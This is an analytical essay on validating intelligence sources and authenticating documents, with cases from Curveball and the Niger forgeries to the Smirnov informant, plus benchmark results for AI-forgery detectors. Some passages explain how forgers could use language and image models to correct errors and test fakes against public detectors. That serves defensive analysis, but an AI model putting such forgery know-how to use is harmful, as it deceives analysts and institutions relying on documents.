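| Another émigré described a mobile facility | A second person told a similar story | No, though it can help a second person prepare one |

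None of these reasons showed that Curveball had worked on a weapons programme. CIA operations officers raised this objection before the war. One argued that the confirmed details showed only that he had been to the location, and asked whether he had learned some of what he knew from published material. According to an email from early 2003, the details analysts could corroborate were either in open literature or visible in images of places that may not have been restricted.

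In 2002, technical detail was still some evidence about a source, because most people could not have described a working fermentation plant. Curveball could because he was a chemical engineer. Language models make similar knowledge available to people without that training, so such detail is now weaker evidence.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10 of every 100 volunteers are genuine and that, before chatbots, 80 percent of the genuine ones and 10 percent of the fabricators could give a technically sound account. The likelihood ratio of such an account is 80 divided by 10, or 8, and a volunteer who gives one has a 47 percent chance of being genuine. If AI lets 60 percent of fabricators give one too, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the chance to 13 percent, barely above the 10 percent for all volunteers.

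A fabricator using a public chatbot would probably find germ weapons a harder subject than most, because the makers of these chatbots try to block detailed help with them. They would be less likely to block help with a story about troop movements or smuggled machine parts.

A modern Curveball could also avoid the mistake about the wall. Mulligan points out that high-quality satellite images, which once only spacefaring countries had, are now free on the internet, and that anyone can order new ones from commercial satellites. A fabricator can study a site before describing it. He has much less control over the evidence of when his employer fired him, which borders he crossed and whether his supposed colleagues have heard of him, because that evidence is in other people's files and memories.

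### The British source and *The Rock*

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had a similar problem with a different source. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war described the case in its 2016 report. In September 2002, while the government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons, MI6 circulated two reports from a new source it was still testing. They described accelerated production of chemical and biological agents, and the second mentioned glass containers. In early October someone pointed out that chemical munitions did not usually contain glass, but that the 1996 action film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads or spheres.

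MI6 had noticed the resemblance. It replied that there were some precedents for glass containers and that it would pursue the matter when it had more material. This was more reasonable than inventing a temporary wall, because the precedents existed, but they showed only that the weapon was possible. The resemblance also suggested where the source might have got his information, and MI6 could settle that only by finding out whether he had access to real weapons. By February 2003 it had concluded that he had been lying over a period of time. It did not tell the prime minister's office, and it withdrew the reports only in July, after the invasion.

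Readers could trace the source's account to the film because he, or whoever supplied the story, apparently copied one memorable and inaccurate detail. A fabricator who checked the same story with a chatbot could learn that glass was unusual and replace it. His account would also draw on so much published material that no reader could trace it to one film. Checking a story against popular culture is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but finding no match is now less reassuring.

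### Validation after 2005

After these failures, the US government made the CIA director responsible in 2005 for coordinating human intelligence across the agencies and setting common standards. No public figures exist for how many fabricators the agencies accepted before and after this change, so known failures can show that the old faults survived in places, but not whether they became rarer.

One such failure killed seven CIA officers and contractors. Jordan's intelligence service had recruited Humam al-Balawi, a doctor who seemed to offer a route to al-Qaeda's leaders. On 30 December 2009 he came to a CIA base near Khost in Afghanistan for his first meeting with the agency's officers and blew himself up. The following year Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, announced that an internal review had found that the agency had not fully vetted him. A Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer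 about Balawi, but the warning was not passed on. Balawi was working for the enemy, which Curveball was not, but both were liaison sources whom the Americans had not questioned directly.

In a more recent case, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the FBI was not following the rules for validating its long-serving informants and had a backlog of them awaiting review. The next year, one of the bureau's long-serving informants, Alexander Smirnov, invented a story about a presidential candidate.

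*Trump’s DOJ Is Helping a Convicted FBI Informant Tied to Russian Intelligence* (Corn, 2026) describes the case in detail. Smirnov, an Israeli American businessman who grew up in Ukraine, told his handler that the head of the Ukrainian energy company Burisma had spoken to him in late 2015 or 2016 about bribing Joe Biden and his son Hunter, supposedly with $5 million each. The handler recorded the claim on a standard form, which clearly stated that it was unconfirmed. The FBI reviewed the claim, which conflicted with Smirnov's earlier statements about Burisma, and decided that it had no merit.

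The FBI did better than the Curveball analysts had. It compared the report with the source's earlier statements and treated the contradiction as evidence against the report. But it apparently did not go on to establish whether he had invented the meeting, which would have required investigating the source as well as his report.

Three years later someone in the FBI gave the form to Republicans in Congress, who made it central to their effort to impeach Biden. According to Free Speech Project's *Ex-FBI informant charged in federal court with lying about Bidens’ role*, James Comer, the chairman of the House oversight committee, had called the claims "very significant allegations from a trusted FBI informant". This is the same mistake as calling Curveball "credible". The FBI's past trust in Smirnov was evidence about his reliability, but Comer used it to support a report that the bureau had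 never confirmed.

The publicity led the FBI to question Smirnov again. He repeated the story and now also claimed that Russian officials had told him about incriminating recordings of Hunter Biden. This time investigators checked his travel records and other information. They concluded that the conversations with the head of Burisma never happened, and agents arrested him in February 2024. He pleaded guilty that December, and in January 2025 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison for lying to the FBI and for tax evasion, as CTV News' *Ex-FBI informant who fabricated bribery story about Biden and his son Hunter* reports.

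Travel records helped to expose Curveball about four years after his first report and Smirnov about three years after his. For this check, an officer needs a claimed date, a claimed place and a record that the source does not control, but no understanding of weapons or bribery. Both men had given dates and places in their first accounts, so officers could have checked travel records first.

It is unclear whether someone else controlled Smirnov. Prosecutors described his contacts with Russians as "extensive" and wrote that his ties to officials linked to Russian intelligence were "not benign". These connections make a Russian operation plausible but do not prove that Moscow gave him the Burisma story. Corn (2026), in *Why Is Trump’s DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?*, notes that neither Congress nor an inspector general has examined how the FBI handled him.

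Smirnov is now trying to withdraw his guilty plea, and the Justice Department under President Trump supports him. In 2025 it joined his request for release during his appeal, but Judge Otis Wright refused, according to Associated Press' *Ex-FBI informant who made up bribery story about the Bidens*. In March 2026 the department filed a brief backing the appeal. The appeal concerns a term in the plea agreement that entitled Smirnov to credit for the time he spent in custody before trial. His lawyers contend that Wright broke the agreement by leaving the calculation to the prison authorities, and Wright has replied that the term required nothing of the court. None of this is evidence that Smirnov told the truth about Burisma. His conviction still stood at the start of September 2026, and prosecutors were due to argue on his side before a court in Pasadena on 17 September.

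### Meeting the source

Mulligan thinks that AI makes personal contact more important. If a friend tells you face to face that he needs money, you can be confident that he does, but the same message is more likely to be a scam if it arrives by email or telephone. He therefore recommends trusting digital messages less by default. Older methods such as the dead drop avoid the problem. An agent leaves a package in a hidden place and the officer collects it later, which gives the officer confidence that the contents come from that agent.

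They do not tell him whether the contents are true. Mulligan acknowledges this, and treats an agent who lies or is mistaken as a separate problem from a forged message. Personal contact therefore helps mainly with identity, one of the four questions. It would have protected the Iranian handler, who never met the soldier he was paying. Curveball's reports did come from Curveball, so confirming his identity would not have shown that they were false.

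Mulligan also divides a message into a part that depends on the truth and a part that is only there to persuade. AI can tailor the persuasive part to the listener's personality. A listener who finds a message convincing then cannot tell whether the facts or the tailoring convinced her, so she should change her mind less than she otherwise would. Mulligan concludes that it may be rational to put less trust in anything communicated outside a personal meeting. But he also expects some agents to rehearse a tailored story with a chatbot and then deliver it in person, so his argument supports discounting persuasive sources in personal meetings too.

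A meeting is useful mainly because the officer can ask unexpected questions and watch the source try to answer them. The meeting with Curveball in May 2000 did little to test his story because the officer had come to assess his exposure to germs. The one in March 2004 succeeded because the interviewers brought satellite images that contradicted him. Mulligan writes that intelligence officers can already receive AI-generated advice during a conversation through a hidden earpiece or special glasses. A source could use the same equipment to answer unexpected questions, so the officer should choose the room and keep the source's devices out of it.

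Personal meetings are also risky, as Mulligan describes elsewhere in his article. Security services can use cameras, face recognition and small drones to follow suspected intelligence officers, and AI lets them search the recordings for signs of a secret meeting. An agent whom they catch faces prison at best. So AI makes meetings both more valuable and more dangerous. The case for insisting on a meeting is very strong for someone like Curveball, who lived safely in Germany. It is much weaker for an official in a closely watched capital, where officers may do better to check his access through records and reserve meetings for questions that only he can answer. Meetings can also endanger the officer, as the one at Khost did.

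### AI as a validator

Several of Mulligan's proposals use AI to validate sources. In one, small drones would watch agents to check whether they work where they claim to, meet the people they say they meet and live as they say they do. This could provide good evidence about a serving official, because it doesn't rely on his word. It would not have tested Curveball's claims, which were about a country he had already left.

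Mulligan also suggests that an AI system should handle the first conversation with people who walk in and offer secrets. Some of them are dangerous, but a station that turns them all away would lose the rare valuable one. A program could probably recognise many disturbed or confused visitors and spare officers the risk of meeting them. It would be less effective against a prepared fabricator, who could use a language model to help him converse convincingly and could practise on a similar system at home. If the program only advises officers on whether to meet someone, as Mulligan proposes at a minimum, its mistakes will do less harm than if it rejects people by itself.

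Mulligan's most striking example is lie detection. In a 2006 review of about 200 studies, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Mulligan cites an AI model that was 98 percent accurate, but warns that it would undoubtedly do worse outside the laboratory.

The figure comes from Yuan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*. Their software measures facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and micro-expressions, which are brief involuntary facial movements. A statistical classifier then sorts speakers into liars and truth-tellers. It scored 98.07 percent on one public set of videos, labelled "real-life", and 98.23 percent on another, MU3D.

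Neither test closely resembles an interview with an agent. MU3D contains 320 short videos in which 80 people speak honestly or dishonestly about someone they like or dislike, with little at stake. The collection that researchers usually call "real-life" has 121 courtroom clips of far fewer speakers. A program can more easily score high by chance on collections this small. If the same person appears in both the training and test clips, the program may partly be recognising faces. Courtroom liars also usually haven't rehearsed for months, as a professional fabricator can.

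Suppose the software really did classify 98 percent of honest agents and 98 percent of fabricators correctly. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 agents, of whom 20 are fabricators, it would flag about 20 fabricators and about 20 honest agents, so half the flags would be wrong. If its accuracy fell to 70 percent in the field, it would flag 14 fabricators and 294 honest agents, and fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. A flag that unreliable might justify another look at an agent's records, but not dismissing him.

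The software also needs video of the source's face, but the Americans knew Curveball almost entirely through written reports that another service had prepared from its own interviews. Even a perfect lie detector would pass a sincere source who is wrong, such as an Iraqi general who believed in chemical weapons that did not exist.

AI could probably contribute more by reading the reports. Curveball's hundred or so reports contained many claims about dates, buildings, routes and colleagues. A language model could list every checkable claim and compare it with satellite images, travel records and the source's earlier statements. It would make some mistakes, but an officer could verify each contradiction it found, which is not possible with a score based on facial movements. This would save work and might catch a discrepancy in the first month instead of the second year.

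Software that checks a source's claims would not decide how analysts respond to a contradiction. In 2001, without such software, two foreign services found the wall that contradicted Curveball's account, and the CIA's analysts explained it away. A service that wants to benefit from faster checking also needs a rule for handling contradictions. For instance, a source's reports could carry a warning until someone other than the analysts who rely on him has resolved each contradiction.

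## Authenticating documents, recordings and images

An examiner can test a document, recording or image without knowing who supplied it. Authentication means examining an item to decide whether it is what it purports to be. A ministry's letter is authentic if the ministry wrote it, even if every statement in it is a lie. A forgery can also illustrate a real event. The *Tehran Times*, for example, invented pictures of damage to illustrate what was reportedly a real missile strike. Exposing a forgery therefore removes a reason to believe a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

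### The Niger papers

The CIA heard about the uranium sale before it saw any documents. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the agency three reports about Niger. One said that Niger and Iraq had signed an agreement for 500 tons of uranium during meetings on 5 and 6 July 2000, and gave what it called the "verbatim text". According to *Case Study*, this fitted reports from 1999 that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was due to visit Niger.

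Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, so in February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who had once served in Niger, to talk to his contacts there. A former prime minister told him he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known if there had been one. He also said an Iraqi delegation had met him in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He had taken this to mean uranium and had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. Wilson had found evidence against a sale and some weak evidence that Iraq was interested in one.

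On 9 October 2002, days after the agencies approved their estimate, an Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome. The State Department passed them to parts of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, because the papers had come through embassy channels. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau told the other agencies that it seriously doubted the papers were authentic. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until several months later.

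Meanwhile, the analysts kept using the old reports to answer questions. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was for a nuclear revival apart from the aluminium tubes. They sent him a paper that cited "fragmentary reporting" about several African countries and left out the doubts. On 28 January President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The CIA had still not examined the documents, and nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked for the line to be removed.

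The United States also gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Reuters reporter recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, needed only hours and a few Google searches to recognise the forgery. In March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

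The CIA examined the papers at about the same time and came to the same conclusion. In April it recalled the three liaison reports because they were based on the same forgeries. In June its analysts wrote that they no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. This wording was right because discovering the forgery discredited their evidence but didn't prove that Iraq had never sought uranium.

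The delay mattered most for the Energy Department's position. The department had correctly rejected the tubes as evidence of enrichment, but it still judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was the only agency to base that judgment partly on the Niger story. One of its analysts later admitted that the department also did not want to deny a nuclear revival just before a war. Exposing the forgery in October might not have changed the department's mind, but it would have made its position much harder to defend.

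### What the forger got wrong

The papers had flawed letterheads, forged signatures, stamps that looked wrong, misspelled words, and incorrect titles for officials and government bodies. The agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision, and one paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Independent adds that one paper bore the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* identifies him as a foreign minister who left office in 1989 and dates the letter 10 October 2000.

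A forger using a current language model would avoid many of these mistakes. The model would correct the spelling without being asked, and would probably catch the wrong weekday if the forger told it to check the dates. With web access, it could also find out who was foreign minister in October 2000. The outdated law would be harder to catch, because that depends on how much of Niger's legislation is online and whether the forger thinks to check.

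A forger using AI would still find the letterheads, stamps and signatures difficult. An image model can copy a stamp from a specimen, but without a specimen the forger has to guess what the stamp looks like. He also has to know which office would stamp such a contract and how that office refers to itself in its letters. People who work there know these things without looking them up. When a reporter from The Independent handed copies to an official in Niger, the official skimmed them and scoffed at the errors. He and a colleague said their government had never seen the papers.

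The same AI tools would help an examiner. A language model can now run the kind of searches Baute did on every name, date and law in a document within minutes. An analyst can also check content without the original, because a wrong legal citation is still wrong after someone retypes the text. If the liaison service's "verbatim text" included the outdated citation, the CIA could have found the mistake about eight months before the papers reached Rome.

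The forgery was poor, but it went undetected at the CIA for months because nobody there examined it. A better detection method would not have helped. AI has since weakened one excuse for waiting, because the initial check now takes an analyst little time.

### Paper, files and places

The oldest methods require the physical object. Examiners compare a document's paper, ink and printing with samples of known age, because a forger can easily use a material that did not exist on the supposed date. In 1983 West German government laboratories exposed diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler as forgeries, partly because the paper contained a whitener that manufacturers introduced only after the war. AI does not help a forger with ink or paper, but he can avoid these tests by sending only a scan or a photograph, as the Israeli defendant did.

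A PDF's text, fonts and record of the software that made it can help show whether it is genuine. The file may also contain earlier versions of a page, because some editing programs add changes at the end of the file and leave the old text in place. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes software that learns these features from an issuer's genuine files, along with the QR codes the issuer prints, and compares a suspect file with them. The comparison has to be specific to the issuer, because a second saved version is suspicious if the issuer normally saves a file once, but normal if it adds a digital signature afterwards.

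To test the software, the researchers changed the issue date on synthetic certificates in several ways. The crudest edit added a new font and left a second version in the file. In more careful edits, they rewrote the whole file and restored the original metadata, or used the font already on the page. A forger who takes these precautions leaves fewer traces. A service also needs genuine files from the same office to apply this method.

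People who judge documents by eye tend to miss such edits. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one of the researchers and used AI coding agents to replace his identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants. This produced 134 forged PDFs with the original fonts, layouts and amounts. The process left some account and taxpayer numbers mismatched, and the researchers knowingly kept them. They then hired three people with loan-processing experience and gave each of them one applicant's documents, without telling them that anything was false.

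The reviewers made 132 judgments and passed 115 of the files as clear. They pointed to something the forgery had changed in only 14 cases, about 11 percent, and each time it was a mismatched or unlinked number. They also complained that some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked the same. The reviewers caught 9 of the 23 cases where two numbers within one file disagreed, 5 of the 78 where the disagreement was only between files, and none of the 31 where there was no disagreement.

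The study used only three freelancers, paid $25 or $30, and gave them no unaltered files, so it can't show how often they would have suspected a genuine one. Still, it suggests that examiners should spend less time on how a document looks and more on whether its details agree with one another. Software can compare every number in a set of documents, but a forger can run the same software before sending them, and Ren and colleagues did not test a set whose details all agreed.

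Analysts can also check the location of a photograph or video by matching its buildings, roads and hills with maps and satellite images, and they use shadows to estimate the time of day. These checks exposed the fake picture of the base in Kuwait. But geolocation tests only the setting. In the AI-made flag videos from Ukraine, the drone footage came from a real place and only the soldier was false, so matching the location could not show whether he was real.

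Examiners can sometimes date a sound recording by the hum of mains electricity. A recorder near mains electricity often picks up this hum faintly, and its frequency varies slightly over time in the same pattern across the whole power grid. If someone has kept a log of the grid's frequency, an examiner can match the recording to the log and may also find places where someone has cut the recording. The method fails if the hum is too faint.

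### Records that the forger does not control

The most reliable checks compare an item with records held elsewhere, which works equally well however convincing the forgery is. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) gives examples from office work: an accountant can compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, a lawyer can compare an image of a contract with the signed original, and someone who receives an official notice can ask the institution whether it is valid. The Busan prosecutors checked the suspect's bank certificate in this way.

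Intelligence agencies often can't ask the issuer whether a document is genuine, because the question would reveal that they have a stolen document and might endanger whoever stole it. In the Niger case they had less reason not to ask, since Wilson had already asked former officials about the same sale. Officials who had secretly sold uranium would also have denied it, so a bare denial is weak evidence. If an official points out that the law cited in the document is out of date, that is stronger evidence, because others can verify it.

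### How detectors work

Detectors are programs that estimate whether software made or altered an item. Most use traces the software leaves. *ForensicHub* (2025) lists irregularities in an image's spatial features and frequencies, and "fingerprints" specific to certain kinds of model.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains several detection methods. NPR checks for regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera would not produce. They arise because many image generators produce a small version of the picture and then enlarge it. SPAI learns the frequency patterns of real images by reconstructing frequencies that have been hidden, then flags images that do not fit those patterns. UnivFD trains a simple classifier on features that a large, general-purpose vision model has already learned. An examiner can also show the image to a chatbot and ask whether AI made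 it.

Other detectors look for an altered area inside a genuine image. TruFor, for example, learns the noise pattern that a type of camera leaves and looks for places where it changes. Alterations are difficult to find in documents because a forger may need to change only one digit. *ForensicHub* notes that altered text usually covers a small area and has the same font and background as the text around it. If an editing program regenerates the whole picture, there may be no boundary between altered and original areas.

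A detector usually gives a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which an item counts as suspect. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on eight sets of documents and found that none worked reliably without adjustment. Many gave altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones but still failed to flag them, because the standard threshold was set for photographs. Altered pixels make up 10 to 30 percent of the image in typical photographic tests but only 0.27 to 4.17 percent in these documents. Resetting the threshold with ten sample images recovered 39 to 55 percent of the lost performance. An agency that keeps genuine and forged specimens from the offices it watches could make the same correction with little effort. However, all eight sets are older than generative AI editing, so newer forgeries may be harder to detect.

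### Test results from 2025 and 2026

In real use, detectors must handle output from generators they were not trained on, text-heavy items, and files that people have compressed or photographed. Four tests from 2026 measure how these conditions affect their performance.

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two commercial AI tools to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real screenshots and photographs of paper in 28 languages and generated 10,000 fakes on similar subjects. *TextRich* has about 12,000 images, including posters, receipts and tables, and its only generator is OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on documents made or edited with 13 generation methods.

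Some results in the table below are given as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What changed | Detector | Easier case | Harder case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing method | TruFor | AUC 0.96 on older photo forgeries | AUC 0.75 on AI-edited receipts and forms | Wu and colleagues |
| Editing method | DocTamper | AUC 0.98 on its own test set | AUC 0.56 on AI-edited receipts and forms | Wu and colleagues |
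| Amount of text | FreqNet | Found 90% of fake scenes without text | Found 27% of text-rich fakes from the same generator | Zhang and colleagues |
| Amount of text | GPT-5.4 | Found 93% of fake scenes without text | Found 38% of text-rich fakes from the same generator | Zhang and colleagues |
| Generator | PROBE | 99.5% accurate on documents from Seedream 4.5 | 51% accurate on documents from GPT-Image-2 | Fu and colleagues |
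| Compression | NPR | Found 81% of fakes in the original files | Found almost none after JPEG compression | Wang and colleagues |
| Photographed screen | GAPL | 79% accurate on the ordinary files | 50% accurate with a screen's interference pattern added | Zhang and colleagues |

Half the images in the accuracy tests were genuine, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. GAPL had the best result in *TextFake*, at 79 percent, and PROBE had the best average in *Beyond Natural Images*, at 70 percent. GPT-5.4 was several months behind OpenAI's best model by December 2026, so newer chatbots may do better.

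Compression and noise can also change the kind of mistake a detector makes. After JPEG compression, the detector DFFreq classified every image in *TextFake* as real. After the researchers added random noise, it classified almost all of them as fake, including 99 percent of the real ones. Applications and websites routinely compress images, so when an examiner receives a file through Telegram, the detector's result may reflect the compression rather than the image's origin.

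NPR may have done well on the original files partly because of their formats. The generated images in *TextRich* were PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so the detector may have used signs of compression to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues saved all their images as high-quality JPEGs, and NPR found only 25 percent of their fakes from the same generator. The two collections also contain different kinds of images, so file format may not explain the whole difference.

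Detectors did worst on edits to documents that had always been digital. When Fu and colleagues used one program to change text in such files, PROBE was 39 percent accurate, worse than guessing. A service should be especially careful with screenshots and electronic forms, which forgers can edit without paper or a camera.

The three studies by Ren, Wu and Zhao and their colleagues share a co-author, Simiao Ren of the company Scam.ai, so they are not fully independent. The other three detector tests also found that detectors struggle with documents, and they come from separate groups at Chinese universities, in one case working with the search company Baidu.

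Detectors for audio and video have a similar problem. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected deepfakes that people had circulated in 2024. The AUC of leading public detectors was 50 percent lower on its videos and 48 percent lower on its audio than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The recordings are now two years old, and the fakes that agencies receive today are probably harder to detect.

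### Is detection a losing race?

Forgers benefit whenever image generators improve, even if nobody improves them for forgery. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately four generators rendered the names and numbers in their instructions. The weakest got 42 percent right, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged its set of images with 95 percent accuracy. The best, GPT-Image-2, got 70 percent right, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 78 percent. Forgers can also run public detectors themselves and keep only the fakes that pass. Wu and colleagues put the cost of an AI edit at about one cent and the time at under a second, so repeated attempts take little money or time.

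Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated, at least for identity documents. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several public image models and found that they could imitate the look of a document but not its structural and forensic features. A summary by Fraunhofer AISEC mentions unstable lettering, textures that are too smooth, and missing material and security features. This is more reassuring for a border guard holding a passport than for an analyst with a photograph of a ministry's letter, since the letter may never have had security features. Forgers also don't need to generate a whole document if they can alter one number in a genuine one.

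Detectors can improve too. Fu and colleagues trained one on document images and had it examine the areas with the most text. It averaged 85 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the best existing detector. It reached 84 percent on documents made by GPT-Image-2, although its fake training images came from a much older model. But it scored only about 61 percent on edits by Google's Nano Banana 2, another recent generator, and did no better than guessing when those edits were to digital documents. *DocShield* (2026) describes a detector that finds altered text and explains its findings. On images it had not trained on, it scored 79.8 percent on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, against 56.4 percent for GPT-4o. Qu (2026), in *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image*, introduces a much larger training set that covers six times as many generators as earlier sets, which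 should help detectors catch fakes from unfamiliar generators.

Even a mediocre detector is useful if the examiner knows how reliable its answers are. In one test, Fu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it passed 95 percent of genuine documents. DDA, one of the better detectors, then flagged 59 percent of the AI-made documents and passed the other 41 percent. A fake was therefore about 12 times as likely as a genuine document to be flagged, while a genuine document was only about 2.3 times as likely as a fake to pass. If half of an agency's incoming documents were fake, a flagged document would have a 92 percent chance of being fake, but one that passed would still have a 30 percent chance. Fakes are probably much rarer than that in most collections, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

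Detection can also make a forger's work harder by forcing him to prepare for several tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an examination of the file, a pixel detector and a check against outside records each catch 40 percent of forgeries, independently of the others. Only 22 percent of forgeries would get past all three. In practice, the checks would probably miss some of the same forgeries. A forger who sends a photograph of a screen, for example, hides the original file and also disrupts the pixel detector. If those two checks then caught nothing, 60 percent of his forgeries would get through, because only the check against outside records would remain.

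An agency can make that trick less useful by asking for the original file, preferably one digitally signed by its issuer, and by giving less weight to evidence that arrives only as a photograph. Real sources sometimes photograph a screen because copying a secret file may leave a record that exposes them. So an agency should not reject such a photograph outright, but it also should not treat a clean result from a detector as evidence that the document is genuine.

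Methods that examine only pixels seem to be falling behind forgers when there is a single image of unknown origin, especially if it has been compressed. Checking content against outside records remains more reliable. The forger of the Niger papers could now produce much better letterheads and get the weekday right. But he would still need the contract to appear in Niger's own records, and an agency would still need to send someone to check them.

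## Corroboration and the independence of sources

Corroboration is support for a report from evidence that does not depend on the same origin. An agency seeks it when, for example, it looks for a reported uranium contract in Niger's own records. Independence is hard to establish because an agency can easily collect many agreeing reports that all trace back to one person.

Repetition can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Each new report from Curveball could feel like further support, although it came from the same man. The Silberman-Robb Commission noticed a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning. *Case Study* warns that a "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic seems to confirm a claim even when they all rest on one source.

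Circular reporting, which is harder to notice, occurs when one agency passes a claim to another without saying where it came from, and the claim later returns as though the other agency had discovered it. The foreign service that partly vouched for Curveball in April 2002 had been reading his reports too, so its opinion relied on the same witness. If it had put his claims into its own assessment and sent that to Washington, a reader there might have taken the assessment as confirmation from a second service.

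Reports are consistent if they could all be true together, which is not enough for them to corroborate each other. Curveball's story was consistent with Iraq's history of hiding weapons from inspectors, but a competent liar would also have told a story that fit that history.

NATO has tried to build this distinction into its numerical credibility ratings for reports. *From Unreliable Sources* explains that under NATO's 2003 standard, a report gets a 1 ("confirmed by other sources") only if it certainly comes from a different source than the existing information. If that is uncertain, the report can get no better than a 2, however many earlier reports it matches.

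### Bayes' rule and a possible forgery

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agency thinks a country is as likely as not to have a secret weapons programme, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the programme exists, a genuine document about it reaches the agency with probability 0.5. A forgery arrives with probability f whether or not the programme exists, and the agency cannot tell a forgery from a genuine document.

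If there is a programme, the agency receives nothing only when both the genuine document and the forgery fail to arrive. This has probability 0.5 × (1 − f), so the agency receives at least one document with probability 0.5 + 0.5f. If there is no programme, only a forgery can arrive, with probability f. The likelihood ratio for receiving a document is therefore (0.5 + 0.5f)/f.

When forgeries are rare and f is 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 50.5, and a document raises the probability that a programme exists from 50 to 98 percent. When f is 0.25, the ratio is 2.5, and an identical document raises the probability only to 71 percent.

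Suppose that f is 0.25 and three documents arrive through three channels. If they are independent, the agency can multiply their ratios to get 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6, and the probability of a programme is 94 percent. If all three go back to one item, genuine or forged, the agency has learned only that this item exists, so the ratio is still 2.5 and the probability is still 71 percent.

Multiplying is correct only if the documents are conditionally independent. This means that if we already knew whether the programme existed, the arrival of one document would not change the probability that another arrives. According to the University of Dundee's *Parallel evidence schemes*, a forensic science text, falsely assuming independence can lead to misleading conclusions, so anyone who assumes it should justify doing so.

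A channel that delivers nothing also provides evidence. In this example, silence is half as likely if there is a programme as if there is none, whatever f is, so each silent channel halves the odds. If one channel delivers a document at f = 0.25 and the other two stay silent, the odds fall to 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.625. The probability of a programme is then 38 percent, lower than before the document arrived. An analyst who counted only the document would put it at 71 percent.

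### "Multiple sensitive sources"

The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgment about mobile germ-weapon plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and the other three had supplied one each.

One of the other sources was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice that he was a fabricator. Another, an asylum seeker, reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making germ weapons, but flatly contradicted this in October 2003. The agency that had interviewed him never explained the contradiction to CIA analysts. The last source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, and *Case Study* gives little more about him.

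Satellite images gave analysts an independent check on the asylum seeker's reporting. He indicated that Iraq was filling germ warheads at a transportable facility near Baghdad, but images of the site did not show one. The analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it from the satellites. A mobile plant might have moved before a satellite passed over, so its absence from the images was weaker evidence than an empty channel in the worked example. But it should have lowered their confidence somewhat, and there is no sign that it did.

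The estimate's wording was accurate in the sense that more than one person had described mobile plants, and so was a July 2002 report to senior policymakers that attributed the information to "defectors". But readers could not tell from either document that nearly all the evidence came from one man. Even the CIA division chief who had heard the warning about Curveball over lunch told the commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

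The estimate could have been accurate in a barely longer sentence that attributed the judgment to one source whom no American had questioned about his claims, and to one report each from two other people. It should have left out the known fabricator.

All four told the same false story about the plants. *Case Study* does not show that they had conferred, and philosophical work on witness testimony suggests that they could have told the same story without doing so.

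### What makes agreement informative

Independent witnesses report only what they have observed themselves. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* with a detective story. One witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that means little if the witnesses concocted it together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

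Inference is the easier of these faults to overlook, because nobody has lied. A reader of the estimate's judgment on chemical weapons could take the tanker trucks, the stockpile and the renewed production for three findings that supported one another, but analysts had observed only the trucks and inferred the other two.

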